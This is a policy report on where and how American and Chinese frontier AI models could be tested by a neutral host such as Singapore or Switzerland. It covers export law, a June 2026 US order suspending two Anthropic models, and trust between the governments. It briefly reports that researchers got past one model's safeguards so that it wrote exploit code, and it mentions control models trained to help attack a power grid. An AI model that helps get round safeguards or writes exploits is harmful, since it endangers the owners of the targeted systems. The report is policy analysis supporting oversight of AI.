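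Controls would also carry the risk that Spiez ran into. Someone could leak that testers in Singapore had found a model willing to help attack a power grid, without mentioning that the host had trained it to do so. The host could prepare by writing down what each control contained and giving both governments a cryptographic fingerprint of the document before testing began. If a minister quoted a control result as a scandal, the host could publish the document, and anyone could use the fingerprint to check that it had not been written afterwards. The testers' contracts should also specify who may answer in public, and how soon, when a government quotes their confidential work.

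## Can Washington or Beijing stop a model from being tested abroad?

Both governments can in most cases. Each has legal power over the companies on its own territory, and in June 2026 Washington used that power to cut foreigners off from two American models within hours. Neither can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Otherwise, whether a government can stop a test depends on where the weights are, who can see them and what the test questions contain.

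### How American export law reaches a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They cover four kinds of transfer, and a test in Singapore could involve all of them:

- An export takes an item out of the United States, for example when a developer flies a drive of model weights from San Francisco to Singapore.
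- A re-export moves the item from one foreign country to another. Singapore would make one if it sent the drive to Zurich for a repeat test.
- An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within one foreign country, as when Singapore's institute passes the drive to a private testing firm across town.
- A deemed export happens inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

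If a Singaporean tester studied a model's weights at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, OpenAI would in effect have exported them to Singapore. Similarly, if a Chinese observer examined American weights in Singapore, that could count as a re-export to China. A host with staff of several nationalities would need to know exactly who can access the weights.

A transfer needs a licence only if a rule requires one for that item, destination, recipient or use. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes one such rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration never enforced it, and BIS formally removed the entry for model weights from its control list on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim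 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS can still control a single company's model without a general rule by sending the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS has not usually counted "potential access" to technology as releasing it, and that a user who sends prompts never sees the weights. The government's best reply is probably that a user can extract some of a model's abilities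 through distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. A tester who holds the weights has little room to argue that nothing was exported, because the weights are almost certainly technology.

### The order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

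After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

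Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. CAISI, which a host would want as its American partner, may therefore also supply the reasons for cutting the host off.

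The letter's legal basis was a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this "without precedent" and notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. On June 23 a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

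Commerce lifted its controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed.

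The government didn't always need an order to restrict a model. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

Politics may also have played a part. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as punishment, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. A host could lose access to a model through no fault of its own, because of a dispute between the developer and its government.

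### What it would have done to a test in Singapore

If Singapore's institute had started a three-week test of Fable 5 on June 10, sending its questions to Anthropic's servers, it would have lost access that Saturday morning, Singapore time, with less than three days of results.

If the weights had already been on a guarded machine in Singapore, the test could physically have continued. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the institute would have broken American law by carrying on. But Anthropic would have needed a licence to release anything more to the institute's staff, and would almost certainly have asked them to stop. If the institute had refused, it would probably never have received another American model.

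The partial clearance on June 26 probably wouldn't have helped the institute. It left the controls on Fable 5 in place, and Anthropic described the organisations cleared for Mythos 5 as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The institute would have had to wait until July 1. By then Anthropic had added a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Any earlier results on Fable 5's safeguards would have been out of date, so the institute would have had to redo much of the test.

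The order could even have disrupted a test of Chinese models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that the restrictions could also apply to internal tools and automated systems that call a controlled model. If Singapore had used Fable 5 to score answers from Kimi, the scoring would have stopped. To avoid this, a host should score answers with a model whose weights it holds.

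### Has Washington exempted foreign testers since?

No published American rule exempts foreign AI safety institutes from such an order. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the June order still applied to foreign testers. The institute was running Mythos 5 again by late July. However, Anthropic did not give it the next version, Mythos 5.1, before the September release, though American organisations did get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* does not establish why, but reports that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier, so any such shift was not universal.

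The rule that removed model weights from the control list also made it harder for Singapore to buy the computers for a test site. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Washington would therefore have to approve the chips for any machine the Singapore government owned.

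The same rule restricts chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million points on the American measure of chip performance, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100s at about 16,000 points each. A test on an eight-chip machine would fall far below it. A host that rented space in a large commercial data centre might still have to check whether the centre reaches the threshold, because the rule counts all the computing power the centre supplies to Chinese companies and can add linked centres together.

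### Beijing's controls on models and data

China is writing a more general rule. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

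China's draft rule on AI exports is the closest thing it has to a rule on sending weights abroad for testing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface, website or app. It also leaves out technology already public through open-source releases. Press accounts mention no exemption for safety tests. The public could comment until November 15, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

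A developer would have to compress a model at the draft's size threshold to fit it on an eight-chip machine for a double-blind test. Most Chinese models that fit would therefore be below the threshold, though a strong one could still need permission because of its abilities.

The exemption for remote access may not extend to unreleased models. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If those talks led to a ban, a developer could not let a foreign tester query such a model, even one running on the developer's own servers in Hangzhou.

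Beijing could also intervene through its data laws. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules, companies need approval from the Cyberspace Administration to send "important data" abroad, and the state secrets law bars them from sending secrets out without permission. It is unclear whether either law covers a model's weights, but both could more easily cover training records or logs of Chinese users' conversations, which a host might want in order to build realistic tests. The regulator seems to be watching for such transfers. In September it was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Claude, according to a Gizmodo report summarised by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

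### Beijing's controls on people

A Chinese developer would probably want to send engineers with its model to set it up and check that the host treated it fairly. Bloomberg reported that since early 2026 China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By late September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips, according to InternetUA.

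China's penalties also became harsher on September 15, when the government gained the power to bar citizens from leaving the country if they break its technology export rules. People who commit offences abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who told AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined". A Chinese engineer who answered a tester's technical question in Singapore might not know until returning to China whether the answer had been an illegal export. Cautious engineers would say little, and the host would lose much of the benefit of having them there.

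Moving a company to Singapore doesn't put it beyond Beijing's reach either. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. Chinese officials worried that the sale would drain technology and talent from China, and Beijing ordered Meta to undo it. Beijing also took steps to limit American investment in Chinese companies with sensitive technology.

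The purchase would have transferred a whole company and its staff to an American rival, whereas a test would leave the model with its owner. Beijing would have less reason to block a test, but the case suggests it would judge a model by where its technology came from, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese developer couldn't safely avoid the export rules by opening an office in Singapore and submitting its model from there.

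### Whose permission would each test need?

| What the host wants to use | Developer or owner | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public American model | An ordinary account | Not normally, but it can cut off access by letter | No |
| Open-weight Chinese model | Only the terms published with the weights | Not for the model, but perhaps for new chips | No |
| Unreleased American model | Yes | In practice, yes | No |
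| Unreleased Chinese model | Yes | Perhaps for new chips | Very probably |
| Test set with weapons knowledge | Yes | Yes, if it contains controlled or secret American material | Yes, if it contains controlled or secret Chinese material |

A host can easily start testing a public American model, but it can also easily lose access. The developer can close the host's account, and the June order showed that the US government can make it do so. American models with published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are exceptions because the export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain.

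An open-weight Chinese model is legally the safest choice. Beijing's draft exempts technology that is already public, and the host can keep its copy even if the developer regrets the release. Beijing could still stop the next model from being released with open weights. A host that wants to compare models over several years should therefore download each version when it appears.

An American developer might be able to send an unreleased model's weights to Singapore without a licence, because no entry on the control list now names model weights. Doing so without asking the US government would be reckless. S&P Global (2026) reports Kessler's warning that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against companies that don't follow the president's June 2026 order on AI, which set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government models up to 30 days before release. The developer would probably let CAISI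 test the model first, then ask whether Singapore could have it. If Chinese observers were to be in the building, Washington would also want to know what they could see.

Testing an unreleased Chinese model abroad would need Beijing's agreement, which might include a licence to export the weights and permission for the developer's engineers to travel. Even querying the model could need approval if the July talks led to new limits. The developer would also have to explain why it was giving a foreign government an early look at a model that might soon compete with American ones.

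Test questions can be harder to move than models. American export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A question about a public fact is unlikely to qualify, but a marked answer that explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen might. Nuclear and military information can come under separate, stricter laws. Officials would have to declassify anything secret or share it under an agreement with the host. China's secrecy law raises the same problem for a Chinese test set.

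Sharing the model's answers might also require permission. According to Harvard Law Review, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contains the necessary information. If an American model in Singapore wrote a workable weapons procedure, the host might need a licence to show that answer to a Chinese observer. The host could avoid much of this difficulty by writing its own questions from public sources and showing observers only the scores, though the test would be less thorough.

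### Would a licence be enough?

A licence would make the test lawful and would name the model, the recipients and the conditions. It would also have broader support inside the American government than an order like the one in June. Commerce could interrupt a test more easily than it could authorise one, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but, according to Kessler, don't need to formally approve an "is informed" letter.

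A licence can also take too long. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS has been processing applications more slowly, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown. If a developer plans to release a model in a month, a licence that takes three months will arrive too late for testing before release. The host would do better to get one approval in advance for a series of tests.

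The exemption of June 26 is a possible template because it named organisations and covered their foreign employees, but Lutnick could have removed any organisation from it the next day. A published rule would be more durable, though Washington could still repeal it. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a more trusted group of countries and gave its government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced computing equipment. That rule does not concern testing, but it shows that Washington can write an exemption for one country.

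Both governments would have to keep a licence or exemption in force, but the host could ask each for notice before it withdrew one. The November chip rule gives some existing data centres 90 days to get a licence and certain shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period. A similar promise to let any test already under way run for another 30 days would have covered the whole interruption in June.

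Short sessions would help too. If orders like the one in June came at random about once a year, one would interrupt about 0.5% of two-day tests and about 39% of six-month tests. The host should therefore do its long preparation with public models and bring in the secret model only at the end.

### Would a treaty or remote testing work better?

A treaty could give the test site the kind of immunity that the OPCW has in the Netherlands, so that local police and courts could not enter the building or seize its contents. An agreement with Singapore alone could do that, but it would not stop Washington or Beijing from giving orders to their own companies. To prevent that, both governments would have to join the treaty and promise to treat transfers to the site as lawful exports, let tests finish once they had started, and not punish staff for taking part.

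A treaty would depend less on day-to-day goodwill than the other available remedies, since breaking it would have worse consequences for a government than withdrawing a letter, but it would take far more goodwill to put in place. In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the administration already opposes anything that resembles global governance of AI. Even with a treaty in force, either country could withdraw, and a developer could still decline to submit its next model.

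It would be much easier to arrange for the weights to stay at home while testers abroad query the model remotely. This fits BIS's published opinions and the exemption for remote access in China's draft. The engineers could also stay at home, so travel limits would matter less. The testers would have shallower access, unless the developer gave them a version without safeguards.

Remote testing is also the easiest arrangement to stop. The developer can cut the connection at any time, on its own initiative or on its government's orders, and the host keeps only the answers it has already received. Moving the weights to Singapore would need more permission at the start, but Singapore would still have a working copy if relations broke down during the test. Washington and Beijing would probably block the transfer for that reason, so the first tests of unreleased models would most likely be remote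 and would last only as long as both governments allowed.

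## How far do Washington and Beijing trust Singapore?

Both governments trust Singapore enough to hold talks there, and companies from both countries invest there. There is no public record of either government accepting an unwelcome finding from Singapore about an AI model from its own country. In November 2026 Washington named Singapore as one of five countries through which it fears advanced chips are reaching China.

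### What Singapore means by neutrality

Singapore has made no legal commitment to neutrality. A permanently neutral country commits to staying out of wars and military alliances, and Austria's constitutional law also rules out foreign bases. Singapore's governments say they will not choose sides between the United States and China. They decide each question on Singapore's own interests and on principles such as respect for international law, and they accept that the answer will sometimes annoy one of the two countries.

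The policy lets Singapore take sides on particular issues. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Singapore restricted exports of electronics and military goods to Russia and banned dealings with several Russian banks, although no United Nations resolution required it to. If Singapore hosted AI tests, it could credibly promise to treat American and Chinese models alike, but not to stay silent on the two countries' other disputes.

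### What its ministers have offered

In October 2024 Chan Chun Sing, then education minister, said Singapore wanted to be "a trusted and neutral place" for collaboration on AI. *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration* (Chia, 2024) reports that Chan had challenged a local university to get the best American and Chinese models working side by side. The university's president said the university already worked with Meta and Alibaba. But Chan thought less sensitive uses of AI, such as design, suited Singapore best.

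Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said in May 2026 that Singapore "will not, and cannot" try to outspend the biggest spenders on AI. It would focus on being a place where people use AI responsibly and understand the risks. GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race* calls this position a "neutral bridge", which is the article's phrase, not Teo's.

Tan Kiat How, Teo's deputy, compared the plan with Singapore's success as a financial centre. Lee reports that Tan argued finance had grown there, despite the small home market, because companies and investors from anywhere could operate with confidence. Tan also called for credible ways to evaluate models that might help with cyberattacks or biological research. That is close to what a US-China test would cover, but neither Tan nor the other two offered to run one. Tan wanted to attract commercial testing to Singapore, with companies finding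 out whether a product works for demanding customers.

### A record of hosting talks

Singapore's best-known diplomatic successes are meetings it has hosted. In November 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, and Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, met in a Singapore hotel, the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949. In June 2018 Donald Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met on Singapore's Sentosa island. Singapore spent about S$16 million on that summit, much of it on security.

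These meetings show that rivals trust Singapore to be discreet and to keep their leaders safe, but not whether they would trust its judgement, because Singapore didn't have to judge anything. When the Trump-Kim talks later stalled, nobody could reasonably blame the host. But if Singapore's own staff found that a Chinese model could attack a power grid, Singapore would be the obvious country for Beijing to blame.

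The record therefore supports Singapore as a place for the two sides to agree on test methods. It gives some support for Singapore as a guarded test site and very little for Singapore as an independent tester. A guarded site would also depend on security and discretion.

### Ties to both sides

Singapore has much closer military ties with the United States than with China. It isn't a treaty ally, but it has let American forces use its air and naval bases under a 1990 agreement that now runs to 2035. American warships and patrol aircraft rotate through Singapore, Singaporean pilots train in the United States, and Singapore has ordered American F-35 fighters. It also holds exercises with the Chinese armed forces, but on a smaller scale.

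The economic ties are more balanced. China has been Singapore's largest trading partner in goods since 2013, while the United States is its largest foreign investor. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports Teo's figure of about 6,000 American companies in Singapore.

AI companies from both countries have set up operations in Singapore. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI committed S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry and announced its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States. Google DeepMind has also opened a laboratory there. OpenAI's commitment is six times the public grant to the centre that houses Singapore's AI safety institute. The two sums pay for different things, but a Chinese developer would notice how much larger OpenAI's is if the institute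 had to grade an OpenAI model.

Tencent has expanded in Singapore, and other Chinese companies such as Alibaba often use it as their first step abroad. An executive at Bright Data, a web-scraping company, told Ang that some Chinese customers need an office in Singapore with local staff because China limits researchers' travel. Such staff could help a host set up a Chinese model when the engineers who built it can't travel.

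Singapore's national SEA-LION project has built on both Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. This is probably the clearest example of Singapore applying its policy to AI, since the project's engineers chose whichever model suited the job. But the weights of both models were already public, so neither company had to trust Singapore with a secret.

### What the chip cases have established

The main American complaint is that Chinese buyers use companies in Singapore to get Nvidia chips that the United States won't sell to China. The complaint intensified in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a strong model despite the export controls. That month, American lawmakers wrote to the White House and singled out Singapore. They urged strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

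Nvidia's accounts made Singapore look suspicious because they attributed 18% of the company's revenue for the year to January 2025 to customers with a billing address there. A Singapore minister told Parliament that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered to Singapore. That explains the accounts, but it doesn't rule out diversion, since a company can arrange a dishonest sale from a Singapore office without the goods entering the country.

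Singapore has brought charges in one group of cases. After an anonymous tip-off, the police investigated servers that had gone through Singapore to Malaysia and probably contained chips under American controls. The main allegation, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), is that executives of the Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the group's own companies would be the end user of the servers. The police have frozen a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

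On November 13, 2026, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe over 917 servers that two companies had bought from Aperia, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies. There is no public record of a conviction in Singapore. Even a conviction might not establish that the chips reached China, because the alleged crime is lying to the suppliers.

The larger case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Its affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). American officials suspect that some of the hardware went to China. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls.

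According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's police opened their own investigation in February 2025 and learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on June 24, when American export officials came to check on its hardware. The police interviewed the company's former chief executive, Alice Huang, the same day and impounded her passport.

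In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information, and for this they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on February 26 and left that day. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

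American authorities suspect Huang of being a Chinese spy. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that China calls the accusation "groundless". Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. An American sceptic could object that Singapore let an important suspect go, but Singapore can reply that it had no case to bring and little help from Washington.

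The American cases are unfinished too. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, so anyone who wants to send them American technology needs a licence and will probably not get one. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim in the rule that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

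In a separate case in March 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro and two others. The three allegedly sent about US$2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in South-East Asia (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). That allegation is about an American supplier and doesn't by itself implicate Singapore.

### What the cases suggest about American trust

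These cases contain no evidence that Singapore's government helped anyone divert chips. In the days around the Megaspeed listing, some of the sharpest American criticism was directed at other Americans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to blacklist Megaspeed and asked whether Nvidia had known its customer.

Washington is stricter with Singapore in its rules than in its rhetoric. The November chip rule treats Singapore the same as Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's exemption for American companies also covers their foreign subsidiaries, so a Google subsidiary in Singapore can qualify but Singapore's own government can't. Washington seems to trust American companies in Singapore more than it trusts the country's own controls.

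The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, according to the Commerce bureau that issued it (BIS 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, so a department that helped write the rule would probably take part if the two governments ever discussed a test in Singapore.

Singapore's legal position may also worry Washington. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. Singapore expects companies to take those controls into account, and prosecutes those that break Singapore law, for instance by lying to a supplier. It can defend this policy as even-handed, since its customs officers would be working for one side if they enforced every American control.

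A host could use this distinction to protect a model. Suppose an American developer sent weights to Singapore on condition that no Chinese citizen saw them. Singapore's police might not act on a breach of American export law alone. But if a tester got the weights by lying about who would have access, the lie itself could be a crime in Singapore, like the alleged lies to Dell and Super Micro. Developers should therefore put the conditions in a contract under Singapore law and require signed declarations from everyone with access.

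The cases also show that Washington may tell a friendly government little. Singapore wanted information about Super Micro and found the company uncooperative. It asked American officials for help in July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since that September, but has received little. In November, Teo declined to speculate on the reasons and said that law enforcement agencies often have grounds for withholding information. If American intelligence accused a tester in Singapore of leaking a model, Singapore might have to respond without seeing the evidence.

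Singapore and the United States are trying to repair the damage. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The two governments have also agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). The chip rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027. If Singapore won an exemption for government computers, that would suggest Washington might trust it with a test site.

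### Why Beijing might doubt Singapore

Chinese officials would probably worry first about Singapore's military ties with the United States. The American navy uses bases in Singapore, and Washington could put pressure on the country in a crisis over Taiwan, when Chinese model weights might be stored there.

Chinese officials could also point to the American companies that help steer the AI Verify Foundation, and to the international testing network that Singapore's safety institute belongs to. The United States chaired the network when it began in 2024, and they could fairly ask why the host's methods should come from a group that has left China out.

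Wong's offer to help with chip checks may reassure Washington but worry Beijing. If the test site used Nvidia chips under an American licence, the licence might allow American officials to inspect them. The June 2025 check at Megaspeed was voluntary, but a company that depends on American chips would find such a visit hard to refuse. A Chinese developer would want to know whether inspectors could enter the room that held its model. The host could limit inspections to the time between tests, after it had erased the machine.

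Beijing could also point to the Entity List. The companies added in November include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba. According to Liang, Apex had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Singapore has worked with other parts of Alibaba on AI safety, so a host would have to check which part of Alibaba it was dealing with before sharing any American technology.

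Chinese-language commentary on Singapore has been both warm and hostile. When the SEA-LION project adopted Alibaba's Qwen in 2025, Chinese technology media presented the choice as a victory over Meta. In September 2016, the Chinese edition of the state-run Global Times accused Singapore of pressing an international summit to mention a legal ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea. Singapore's ambassador called the report false, and the newspaper's editor defended it. Some of that hostility came from disappointment. About three-quarters of Singapore's citizens are ethnic Chinese, and Chinese commentators sometimes expect more sympathy from it than from other countries in the region. A test result that hurt a Chinese company might disappoint them in the same way.

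### What an unwelcome finding could cost

Both powers have acted against Singapore despite good relations. In November 2016 Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan, and held them for about two months. Hong Kong treated this as a licensing offence by the shipping company, but Beijing used it to object to Singapore's military training in Taiwan. In April 2025 the United States put a 10% tariff on Singapore's exports, although the two countries had a free trade agreement and the United States sold Singapore more than it bought. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong described the tariff to Parliament as "not actions one does to a friend".

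An unwelcome test result could harm Singapore more than those disputes did. Washington could refuse chip licences, slow weapons sales or cut off access to American models, as it did for all foreigners in June 2026. According to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), the chip rule alone could end the region's data centre boom. Beijing could delay cargo, discourage investment or tell Chinese developers to stay away, and the Manus takeover showed that its orders can reach companies based in Singapore. Singapore's trade is worth about three times its annual output, so even a modest disruption to trade would hurt its economy.

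Neither power would necessarily retaliate over a single test. In 1994 President Bill Clinton asked Singapore for clemency for Michael Fay, an American teenager sentenced to six strokes of the cane for vandalism. Singapore reduced the sentence to four strokes and carried it out. The American trade representative then opposed letting Singapore host the first ministerial conference of the World Trade Organization, but Singapore hosted it in 1996, and its defence ties with Washington kept growing. The episode suggests that Singapore can refuse a powerful partner without lasting damage to relations, though Fay's sentence mattered much less to American security than a frontier model would.

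The Megaspeed case is weak evidence of whether Washington accepts Singapore's conclusions. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company 11 days after Singapore published its account, but this did not contradict Singapore's findings, because the police were still investigating and had reached a conclusion only about Huang. The department can blacklist a company because of a risk alone, without the evidence of a crime that the police needed. Washington could likewise accept a reassuring AI test result and still restrict the model because some risk remained.

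In July 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, announced that a hacking group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. The security company Mandiant had linked the group to China. Shanmugam named no country, but the Chinese embassy objected to reports that made the connection. Singapore's caution was reasonable, because attributing an attack to a state is difficult and can start a dispute without stopping the hackers. An independent tester of AI models could not be so discreet, because it would have to say which country's model had failed.

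### Does depending on both make Singapore fair?

Singapore's supporters can reply that needing both powers gives it a strong reason not to favour either. If investigators showed that Singapore had altered a result to please Washington, it would lose Beijing's trust and probably some of the business that depends on its reputation. In July 2025, in remarks quoted by Ang, Wong made a similar point when he described stability and trust as assets that "others would die to have". A larger country could more easily survive a scandal over one test.

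This is a good reason to expect Singapore to treat the two sides alike, but its results could be even-handed and still too mild. A host that fears both powers may be tempted to call every awkward result inconclusive, or to choose tests that no model is likely to fail. The two governments would then learn little from the tests, even though they could not complain of bias.

The temptation to soften an unwelcome result depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose Singapore would suffer harm *A* from retaliation if it reported the result honestly, and harm *R* to its reputation if it were caught softening the result. If the chance of exposure is *q*, honesty does Singapore less harm only when *qR* is greater than *A*. If *A* is 10 and *R* is 40, in the same unit, *q* must be above 25%.

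For an open-weight model, *q*, the chance of detection, could be high because any laboratory can repeat the test. For a secret model that only Singapore has tested, *q* might be 5%, and softening the result would have an expected loss of only 2, compared with 10 for reporting it honestly. These figures are invented, and officials may be honest even when they stand to lose by it. But the example shows that Singapore's dependence on both powers is least reassuring for unreleased models, for which an outside test would be most useful.

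The two governments could raise *q* by having a second team repeat some of the tests, and by slipping in models with planted faults to see whether Singapore reports them. They could also lower *A* by promising not to punish Singapore for a result it reached by the agreed method. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because a government can always give another reason for refusing a chip licence or holding up a shipment. It would be more believable if Singapore published the finding with a statement that the test followed the plan, signed by both American and Chinese observers before anyone saw the scores. Either government would then find it harder to blame Singapore for the result.

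## Would Switzerland or another host be better placed?

Switzerland is a stronger candidate than Singapore to house a test site, but a weaker one to do the testing. It has a long legal tradition of neutrality, good universities and a large public supercomputer. But no Swiss state body appears to test frontier models, and the published plans for the country's 2027 AI summit don't mention testing them. Most other candidates would find it harder to win over at least one of the American and Chinese governments.

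### What Swiss neutrality requires

Switzerland has been neutral for most of the past 400 years, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland's policy of neutrality*. The great European powers recognised its neutrality in 1815, and the Hague Conventions of 1907 set out the duties of neutral states. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs says these duties require a neutral state to stay out of wars, defend itself, stop countries at war from using its territory, and treat those countries equally when it exports war material.

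These duties concern wars between states. The United States and China are at peace, so the law of neutrality does not oblige Switzerland to treat an American and a Chinese model alike. A Swiss promise to do so would be a matter of policy, as Singapore's would be. The constitution requires the government and parliament to protect neutrality, but the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs describes it as a means to an end. The Swiss government took the same view in a report after Russia invaded Ukraine (Swiss Federal Council, 2022).

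Neutrality law would matter much more if the United States and China went to war, for instance over Taiwan. Switzerland could not then let either side use its territory for the war. American security staff measuring a Chinese model's hacking ability in Zurich might count as such use, and Switzerland would probably shut the site. Any agreement to host tests there should specify what would happen to the models' weights if the site were shut, for example that they would be erased before anyone left the building.

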